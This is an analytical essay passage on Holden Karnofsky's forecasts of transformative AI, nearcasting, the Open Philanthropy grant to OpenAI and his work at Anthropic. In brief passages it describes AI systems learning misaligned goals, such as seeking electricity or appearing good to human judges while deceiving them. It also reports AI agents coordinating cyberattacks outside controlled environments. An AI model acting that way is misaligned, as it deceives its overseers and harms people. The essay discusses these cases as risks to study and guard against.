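Karnofsky thought AI could cause the acceleration by restoring a process that had driven growth for most of history. Suppose eight people grow eight units of food, and each has one idea that raises the harvest by half. The eight ideas multiply the harvest by 1.5^8, or about 25.6, to 205 units. That feeds 205 people, who have 205 ideas. Each round produces more minds than the last, so growth speeds up.

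A couple of centuries ago the loop weakened. Population growth levelled off, and extra resources made people richer instead of more numerous. Since then the supply of human minds has limited the supply of ideas.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky coined the name PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) for AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Because people can copy software, a richer economy could run more copies of PASTA. These would produce more ideas, including ideas for cheaper and better copies, and those ideas would make the economy richer still. AI that only helps human scientists doesn't complete this feedback loop, because the pace of research still depends on the humans.

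PASTA is defined by what the AI gets done, so it need not be conscious. A system that invents a better battery adds as much to growth whether or not it feels anything. PASTA also need not be a single superintelligence. Karnofsky expected many systems, some writing papers, some checking them for errors and others managing the work, until together they could do everything that had once required a person. He considered PASTA narrower than artificial general intelligence and hoped the new term would avoid some of the associations from the older debate.

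Karnofsky saw the same dangers of accident and misuse as in 2016, but he gave a new example of how a system trained by trial and error might learn the wrong goal. A system rewarded whenever it gained control of more electricity, which often accompanies technical progress, might begin to pursue electricity for its own sake. Its makers might not notice the change until the system was very capable.

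Economists have raised two main doubts about explosive growth. The first is that good ideas become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The second is that tasks that are hard to automate limit overall growth. The philosopher David Thorstad made both points in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, and added that physical limits and weak returns to extra computing power would slow an AI's attempts to improve itself.

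Thorstad criticized the idea of runaway self-improvement, but Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on it. Vast numbers of human-level researchers would be enough for his feedback loop. New ideas getting harder to find wouldn't stop the loop either, as long as the number of minds grows faster than the difficulty. Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. PASTA by definition removes the human ones, but cells still take time to grow and factories take time to build.

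Open Philanthropy's main report on the question, by Tom Davidson, defined explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year. Davidson found no good economic reason to dismiss transformative AI this century, and concluded that, on one plausible view, sufficiently advanced AI would cause explosive growth.

### When PASTA might arrive

In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky gave his probabilities for transformative AI, by which he mainly meant PASTA, along with the estimates he based them on.

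| Forecast | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's own | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Past effort alone | 8% | 13% | 20% |

The last row comes from a report that considered only how long people had tried to build such AI, how much they had invested, and that they hadn't yet succeeded. Survey respondents gave much later dates when the question was worded differently.

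Karnofsky relied most on biological anchors, a method that Ajeya Cotra developed at Open Philanthropy in 2020. As he explained in *Forecasting transformative AI*, it has four main steps:

1. Estimate the size of the AI model. Cotra assumed about ten times the computing power of a human brain, in case artificial networks were less efficient. The largest models of 2021 were not yet 1 percent as big as a brain.
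2. Estimate the cost of each attempt at the task. Training requires a huge number of attempts, and an attempt that takes days of thought costs far more than one that takes a second.
3. Multiply these out to get the price of training. For the hardest tasks in 2021, it was around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.
4. Project how fast computing will get cheaper and how much companies will be able to spend, perhaps $1 trillion or more. The forecast date is when they can afford the training.

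Reviewers disagreed most about the second step. A model that writes the next sentence well may be able to write a whole essay by repeating that short task, without needing a million attempts at whole essays in training. If scientific work can also be split up this way, training would take much less computing power and the forecast date would be earlier. On the other hand, Cotra assumed that computing power was the main obstacle, but setting up useful practice for a task like scientific research might prove very hard.

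Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in late 2021. He argued that the brain and a computer use computation so differently that you can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. Earlier forecasters had also based their estimates on the brain, and their dates proved wrong. He expected researchers to find better methods long before anyone could pay for Cotra's brute-force training, and he suspected that her median of about 30 years was merely the field's traditional guess. The dispute mattered because the report was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* points out.

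Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky was mostly attacking assumptions Cotra had not made. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on AI timelines. He argued that by 2100 it might be affordable to perform as many computations as all animal brains in history have. If even such a crude approach becomes affordable this century, he would be surprised if no cleverer one worked sooner.

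This is a good defence of the claim about the century, but Karnofsky also used the report for nearer dates. He wrote that he found the arguments for an earlier date stronger, but that his best guesses were similar to Cotra's because he preferred to err on the conservative side. A late forecast isn't obviously cautious for a funder preparing for a possible disaster.

Karnofsky acknowledged that no expert consensus supported any of these numbers. In 2012 he had held the lack of expert support against MIRI, but now he argued that no field of AI forecasting existed, that waiting decades for one could be disastrous, and that publishing the claim was the best way to attract a devastating rebuttal if there was one. He accepted "some risk of self-delusion and insularity" in order to notice important problems early.

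The later dates now look too late. Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 by the time Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, compared the main forecasts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, the AI company where Karnofsky now works. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI itself. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

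*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) models the effect of bottlenecks by assuming that researchers' labour L and computing power for experiments C matter equally, so that the rate of software progress is proportional to √(L × C). If C is unchanged, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Because software is only one source of progress in AI, it has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra also allowed for ideas getting harder to find, and guessed that AI was now multiplying researchers' labour about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

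Her estimate depends on the assumed formula, and the staff's on their impressions. If the estimates are roughly correct, each side of the argument about growth is partly right. Multiplying the labour by ten did speed up progress, but it only doubled the speed, so the bottleneck is real.

Cotra added that a naive extrapolation would predict superintelligence within a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR had studied only the automation of AI research. Getting from there to AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything may require data from other fields, which AI researchers can't produce by themselves. He also suspected that more computing power for experiments explained part of the acceleration.

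PASTA requires AI to take over research in general, so Anthropic's experience doesn't yet amount to it. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky judged that AI still fell short of a good human team at research and development. He thought the most likely early warning that this was about to change would be the automation of AI research. Once AI systems matched human AI researchers one for one, he saw a 50 percent chance that the next six to 12 months would bring as much progress as several earlier years.

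He illustrated his uncertainty by imagining a company that suddenly gains a million copies of its few dozen best researchers but no extra chips. Perhaps little would change, because experiments need computing power. But AI companies would be delighted to hire even one more such researcher, which suggests that talent matters a good deal.

His 2021 estimate of a more than 10 percent chance by 2036 has held up, though as a minimum it was hard to get wrong. Redwood Research's more recent *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 percent. Like Karnofsky, skilled forecasters in a 2022 tournament expected a longer wait. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they too put a 50 percent chance on advanced AI by 2060, and only a 3 percent chance on the necessary computing power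 being attainable by 2030. Karnofsky was right to take the possibility seriously before most people did, but the date he expected was too late.

### Nearcasting

The series left Karnofsky with the practical problem of how grantmakers should choose what to fund when transformative AI might arrive at any time over several decades, and by unknown methods. An action that helps in one future could do harm in another.

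In *AI strategy nearcasting*, Karnofsky (2022) proposed answering strategic questions as if transformative AI were coming soon, in a world much like today's. He took the name from "nowcasting", in which election analysts ask who would win if people voted today, which is easier than predicting the result on election day.

His main example was an imaginary company called Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they can build something like PASTA within a year. They train their systems much as companies did in 2022, by rewarding behaviour that human judges approve of, and they can't see clearly how the systems reach their decisions. They can wait six to 24 months for safety without a competitor releasing something similar and less safe.

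Karnofsky then asked how Magma should use that time to reduce the risk that its AI would pursue goals of its own. Under his assumptions, human approval shapes the system, so it might learn to look good to its judges instead of doing what they want, and Magma can plan for that failure. His suggestions included having some AI systems check the work of others and searching for situations in which a system would misbehave. Without assumptions about how the system learns, it would be hard to say whether either measure made sense.

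Karnofsky also thought that plans made through nearcasting would be most useful if AI came soon, because people would then have little time to think. He added that analysts could repeat the exercise every few years and learn from how their answers changed, although he didn't consider this a good feedback loop.

A wrong assumption can make a nearcast's conclusions wrong. Karnofsky warned that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures and that any nearcast would look silly in some respects later. He also thought his scenario moved too abruptly from an ordinary world to a transformed one. The extra six to 24 months may be the most doubtful part. Magma would have that time only if it had a large lead or its rivals were equally careful, and in the 2025 interview Karnofsky said that too many AI developers had no wish to slow down. If Magma had only a few weeks, it would need a different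 plan.

Nearcasting assumes that transformative AI may come soon. By late 2026, many people in the field have come to forecast this, which makes the method more useful than it was in 2022, when Karnofsky's median forecast was 38 years away.

### Who took up the ideas

There is better evidence that the series found readers than that it changed their minds. 80,000 Hours interviewed Karnofsky about it and gave it its own page, *This could be the most important century*, which also directs sceptics to MacAskill's essay. Given who funded 80,000 Hours, though, this was partly one branch of the movement promoting another. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called Cold Takes one of the most interesting blogs on the internet, but he was introducing Karnofsky as his guest in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. Epoch AI included Karnofsky's numbers among the main forecasts based on judgement,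 which is stronger evidence because other researchers were using his work.

Karnofsky's terms had mixed success. Writers on economic progress used PASTA to describe a possible escape from slow growth, and other AI safety researchers worked through the Magma scenario in their own posts. In the debate over METR's findings, however, Cotra and Tadepalli write about automating AI research and development, which is close to Karnofsky's idea but narrower and easier to measure.

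The series can't explain Open Philanthropy's move into AI, which came years earlier. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls that when he joined in 2019, the organisation was already starting a team to test the beliefs behind its priorities, which somebody had summed up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Karnofsky's posts made that reasoning public and may have brought in people who would not have read the technical reports, though how many is unknown. ChatGPT appeared little more than a year after the series and gave millions of people a separate reason to take AI seriously, so even readers who now credit Karnofsky may overstate his influence.

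## How do supporters and critics judge his influence?

Karnofsky's critics and supporters argue more about his decisions than his writing. Critics still object, for example, to Open Philanthropy's March 2017 grant to OpenAI, which gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years and Karnofsky a seat on its board.

### The OpenAI grant

OpenAI, then a little over a year old, had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership. Explaining the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership and much less from the money. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He and one other board member would oversee safety and governance, and he would press for work on alignment and on the policy problems that advanced AI might create.

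The reasoning followed hits-based giving. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also distrusted plans for events more than ten years away, and expected close contact with a leading laboratory to help it react to whatever happened. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, were clearly leading laboratories.

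Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Its rules allowed such ties if staff declared them. But Open Philanthropy wrote that it had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on its technical advisers' views. Staff also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations, though outsiders can't tell how much those opinions counted.

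Some people thought the OpenAI board seat was cheap because the $30 million grant was only about 3 percent of the money OpenAI expected to have. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Ben Hoffman (2017) argued that if the sum meant so little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He worried that newcomers would see the same funder behind OpenAI and MIRI and assume that everyone who had studied the matter approved of both.

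Commenters objected that OpenAI had famous founders and hardly needed the endorsement. One added that OpenAI's $1 billion had only been pledged, so Open Philanthropy's money might have mattered. Hoffman replied that this made things worse, since Open Philanthropy would then be enlarging an organisation he believed increased the danger.

The grant probably mattered to OpenAI. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so the grant's $10 million a year came to nearly a third of its spending. But OpenAI had other pledges to draw on, and it could have turned to investors before 2019, when it created a for-profit arm. The grant may therefore have done little to speed up AI.

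The value of Open Philanthropy's partnership with OpenAI depends mainly on what Karnofsky achieved on OpenAI's board, where he served until 2021. Open Philanthropy planned to review the partnership informally every year and more deeply after three, and to ask whether it had changed anything OpenAI did. It has not published a detailed answer. The departures of late 2020 are not encouraging, because the people Karnofsky knew best at OpenAI lost confidence in its leaders while he was on the board. The Amodeis and several colleagues left to found Anthropic, and former employees told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

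Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021. It is unclear how much she owed her seat to Karnofsky. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman, but he returned within days and she left the board. The episode suggests that directors willing to challenge OpenAI's management could win a vote but lack the power to enforce it.

Karnofsky defended the grant in his interview with Patel, while he was still co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. He agreed that faster progress in AI was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also asked people to judge the grant separately from OpenAI, because much of the grant's purpose was to give Open Philanthropy a part in early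 decisions.

That is a fair distinction, but it rests the defence on the part of the story the public knows least about. Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important, but whether it gained much influence there is far more doubtful. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article which reports that Dustin Moskovitz, the donor behind the grant, later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business.

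### Working inside an AI company

In 2023 Karnofsky took leave from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety himself. With Christiano and METR's staff, he helped develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy, in which an AI company sets out the protections it will need once its models reach certain abilities. If a model could help an ordinary person make a biological weapon, for example, the company would have to make its safeguards hard to get around.

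He then became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, where he studied the most imminent security risks from AI and their possible early warning signs. According to his Carnegie profile, he had financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through Daniela Amodei, who was by then his wife and Anthropic's president.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company did not announce the hire but confirmed it to Mathews and Goldman (2025), who reported it in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*. Much of his work there concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. He also studies which dangers the company should prepare for, including the risk that a small group of people could use AI to seize power.

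Karnofsky gave his reasons in the July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, arguing that a company with leading models can reduce risk in ways that others can't. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy, attract talented people by behaving responsibly so that rivals have to do the same, and publish evidence about how the most powerful systems behave. He cited Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help. They took a lot of work to build but were meant to be cheap to run.

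He also had a more personal reason to join Anthropic. The great advantage of a nonprofit is its neutrality, and nobody would regard the husband of Anthropic's president as neutral wherever he worked. This is a good reason for him to join, though it has little bearing on anyone else's choice. His marriage had also put him at a professional disadvantage, since a grantmaker in AI needs some neutrality too.

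Critics usually object that Anthropic speeds up the AI race by competing in it. Karnofsky answered that many developers don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, so they wouldn't slow down if the cautious ones left. He expected progress to slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies. He would like the whole industry to slow down, and said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause.

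This reply is stronger for 2025 than for 2017. Karnofsky accepted that such a withdrawal would have slowed AI considerably more ten years earlier, when there were fewer developers. He still thought the effect would have been moderate, and that people would have made little use of the extra time. Critics of the OpenAI grant could reasonably take his point about the larger slowdown as a concession. His point about the extra time is harder for them to dismiss, because very few people were working on safety then.

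The scaling policies have caused a separate dispute. Many people understood them as promises that a company would stop, alone if necessary, when it couldn't meet its own safety standards. Karnofsky said he and METR had never intended this. METR's original proposal let a company continue if its competitors were going ahead with equally poor protections, provided it was open about what it was doing. The policies were meant to push companies to improve their protections and to give regulators something to build on. He noted, for example, that Anthropic's security team got more staff after saying it couldn't otherwise meet the new policy.

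Anthropic revised its policy in 2026. In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky had said he wanted the next version to set ambitious targets that the company could reach, allow more flexibility in how to reach them, and include no commitment to pause on its own. He admitted that some companies had made promises they would not have kept, and was surprised that people treated revisions as a betrayal.

Karnofsky is probably right that a pause by one company would achieve little if its rivals carried on. But if a policy lets a company continue whenever its rivals do, it offers the least protection in a close race, when outsiders most wanted it to hold. He said only regulation could bind everyone, and he found the prospects for it very disappointing.

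His family's stake in Anthropic makes all of these arguments harder to judge. In the interview, host Rob Wiblin estimated it at tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the concern legitimate. He said he had never cared much about money, but told listeners not to trust him and to examine his arguments instead. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion when he joined and $1.75 trillion, about 29 times as much, by the end of its first day on the stock market in November 2026 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). The price has fallen a good deal since. Still, the IPO created enormous fortunes for the seven cofounders (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*), so Wiblin's estimate is almost certainly far too low now.

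Several people who had once seen Anthropic as an ally turned against it in 2026. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. Anthropic replied that it still wanted AI companies to compete on safety. Dario Amodei compared Anthropic's pace to driving at 90 miles an hour when it could go 200.

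*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a longer critique, argues that Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it can control and then plans to pause and use its lead for alignment research. It grants two of Karnofsky's points, that commercial success brings political influence and that Anthropic has probably improved its competitors' safety practices. But it expects the lead to last less than a month, compared with six to 24 months for Magma, the imaginary company in Karnofsky's nearcast.

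A short lead might still be useful. Karnofsky suggested in 2025 that even a few months with AI at about human level could provide millions of person-years of work, much of it on safety. That is true only if the AI systems work honestly and people can tell good results from bad. A company with less than a month would have little time to check.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks a company can be the best available and still not be good enough. He thinks Anthropic is well suited to the task if safety mainly requires care and competent management, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if the technical problems go well beyond that. Karnofsky is more hopeful. He thought humanity was handling AI about as badly as it could, yet gave it roughly even odds of a good outcome. Much of the disagreement about his move to Anthropic stems from the unsettled question of how hard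 it is to make AI safe.

### One main funder

Karnofsky's successor at Open Philanthropy, Alexander Berger, credited him in 2024 with shifting the organisation towards catastrophic risks. Supporters say Karnofsky built a field before most people saw the need for one. He is more modest about the early work, and told 80,000 Hours that a few years earlier almost nothing people did about AI had a direct effect, apart from raising awareness and practising good habits. By 2025 he could list 39 kinds of useful project. If he is right, the early grants mattered mostly because they trained people who were ready when there was more to do.

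Some critics think the poor lost out because of the shift toward AI risk. GiveWell estimates that its best charities can save a life for very roughly $5,000. At that price, the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by about the end of 2023 could have saved some 67,000 lives, provided the charities could have used it all equally well. Karnofsky would once have sympathised with these critics. In 2014 he said, in a remark Patel later read back to him, that he could see a way to do a lot of good in Africa but not in the far future.

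He now thinks work on AI helps far more people per dollar, because so many lives depend on how the transition to AI goes. The critics can point to actual lives, while his case relies on a small and unknown chance of preventing a disaster. But their calculation assumes the AI money would otherwise have gone to global health, and Open Philanthropy had many other causes. The planned 2026 surge in its global health grants also weakens their complaint.

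There is less evidence about whether the funder's size discourages dissent. In 2021 the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a critique of the study of existential risk, and Cremer wrote that some senior colleagues had tried to stop it for fear of offending funders. The fear she describes can silence people even if no funder would have punished them, and it is hard to measure because those most affected don't speak up.

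Open Philanthropy tried to expose its reasoning to outsiders. Carlsmith, who led the team that studied its main beliefs about AI, recalls that the team wrote for a thoughtful reader who didn't trust the staff or their advisers. They wanted that reader to be able to follow the argument and either accept it or show where it went wrong. They modeled this approach on GiveWell's public analysis of malaria nets. It was a better safeguard than most foundations offer, but critics who depend on Open Philanthropy for funding may still hesitate to challenge it. Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, so two of the people who shaped the funder's thinking now work there.

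Other critics object to the subject matter. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued in 2022 that effective altruists' money was drawing researchers towards imagined superintelligence while companies were already building systems that harmed people. Karnofsky's programme did prioritise catastrophe from the start, but some of the dangers he worried about are no longer hypothetical. The New York Times article that Jacobine quotes describes recent cases of AI agents coordinating their own cyberattacks outside controlled environments. Research on controlling such agents now helps with present harms too, though it does little for people who are refused loans by biased systems.

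The field's dependence on one donor may soon decrease. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic's figures for investors pointed to enormous sums about to reach nonprofits. If much of that money goes to AI safety, researchers will have more funders, but many of those funders will owe their fortunes to one AI company. Researchers might find it no easier to criticise Anthropic than to criticise Open Philanthropy.

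Moskovitz and Cari Tuna were also early investors in Anthropic, and Moskovitz was a non-voting observer on its board. In early 2025 they transferred their shares, now worth billions, to a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from a sale. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so it is not publicly known whether their foundation, Good Ventures, holds the shares.

### Other explanations of the shift

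Karnofsky has never claimed to have invented the case for working on AI risk, and he told Patel that the most important century was "not my idea at all". A commenter on Hoffman's post complained that the people who worried about AI early had suffered badly for it socially, and that the money then went to more respectable people who had dismissed the problem three years earlier.

The ideas can be traced to MIRI and Bostrom, and Bostrom's book helped change Karnofsky's mind. But their work alone doesn't explain the funding for AI risk work, because MIRI had made much the same argument for years and remained small.

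80,000 Hours better explains why people went to work on AI risk than Karnofsky's influence does. It began giving career advice in 2011, years before Open Philanthropy funded it, and many people who later worked on AI risk said it influenced them. Open Philanthropy's money then helped it reach more people, so after that point its influence is hard to separate from Karnofsky's.

The donors also had their own views. The New York Times describes Moskovitz as having been intrigued and troubled by AI for years, and Tuna had to approve Open Philanthropy's grants. In November 2026 Moskovitz said that he and Tuna had invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should all slow down. Karnofsky would also like everyone to slow down, but he had argued that Anthropic should not give up its leading position while others went ahead. Moskovitz clearly doesn't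 just repeat his former adviser's opinions, but this is weaker evidence of the donors' independence in 2015 and 2016, when they relied on research that Karnofsky ran.

AI progress may be the strongest rival explanation for the shift. When Patel asked what had changed since 2014, Karnofsky attributed more than half of his change of mind to studying the subject longer and nearly half to advances in AI. Those advances would have impressed people without him, and were impressing almost everyone by the time ChatGPT appeared.

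Bostrom's book and the news about deep learning explain less about Open Philanthropy's turn to AI risk in 2016. Every large foundation had access to both, yet Karnofsky knew of none that had funded work on AI risk on a large scale. Unlike those foundations, Open Philanthropy had Karnofsky, but it also had donors willing to back unusual causes and close ties to a community that had discussed AI for years. Comparing it with other funders therefore can't show which of these led it to act differently.
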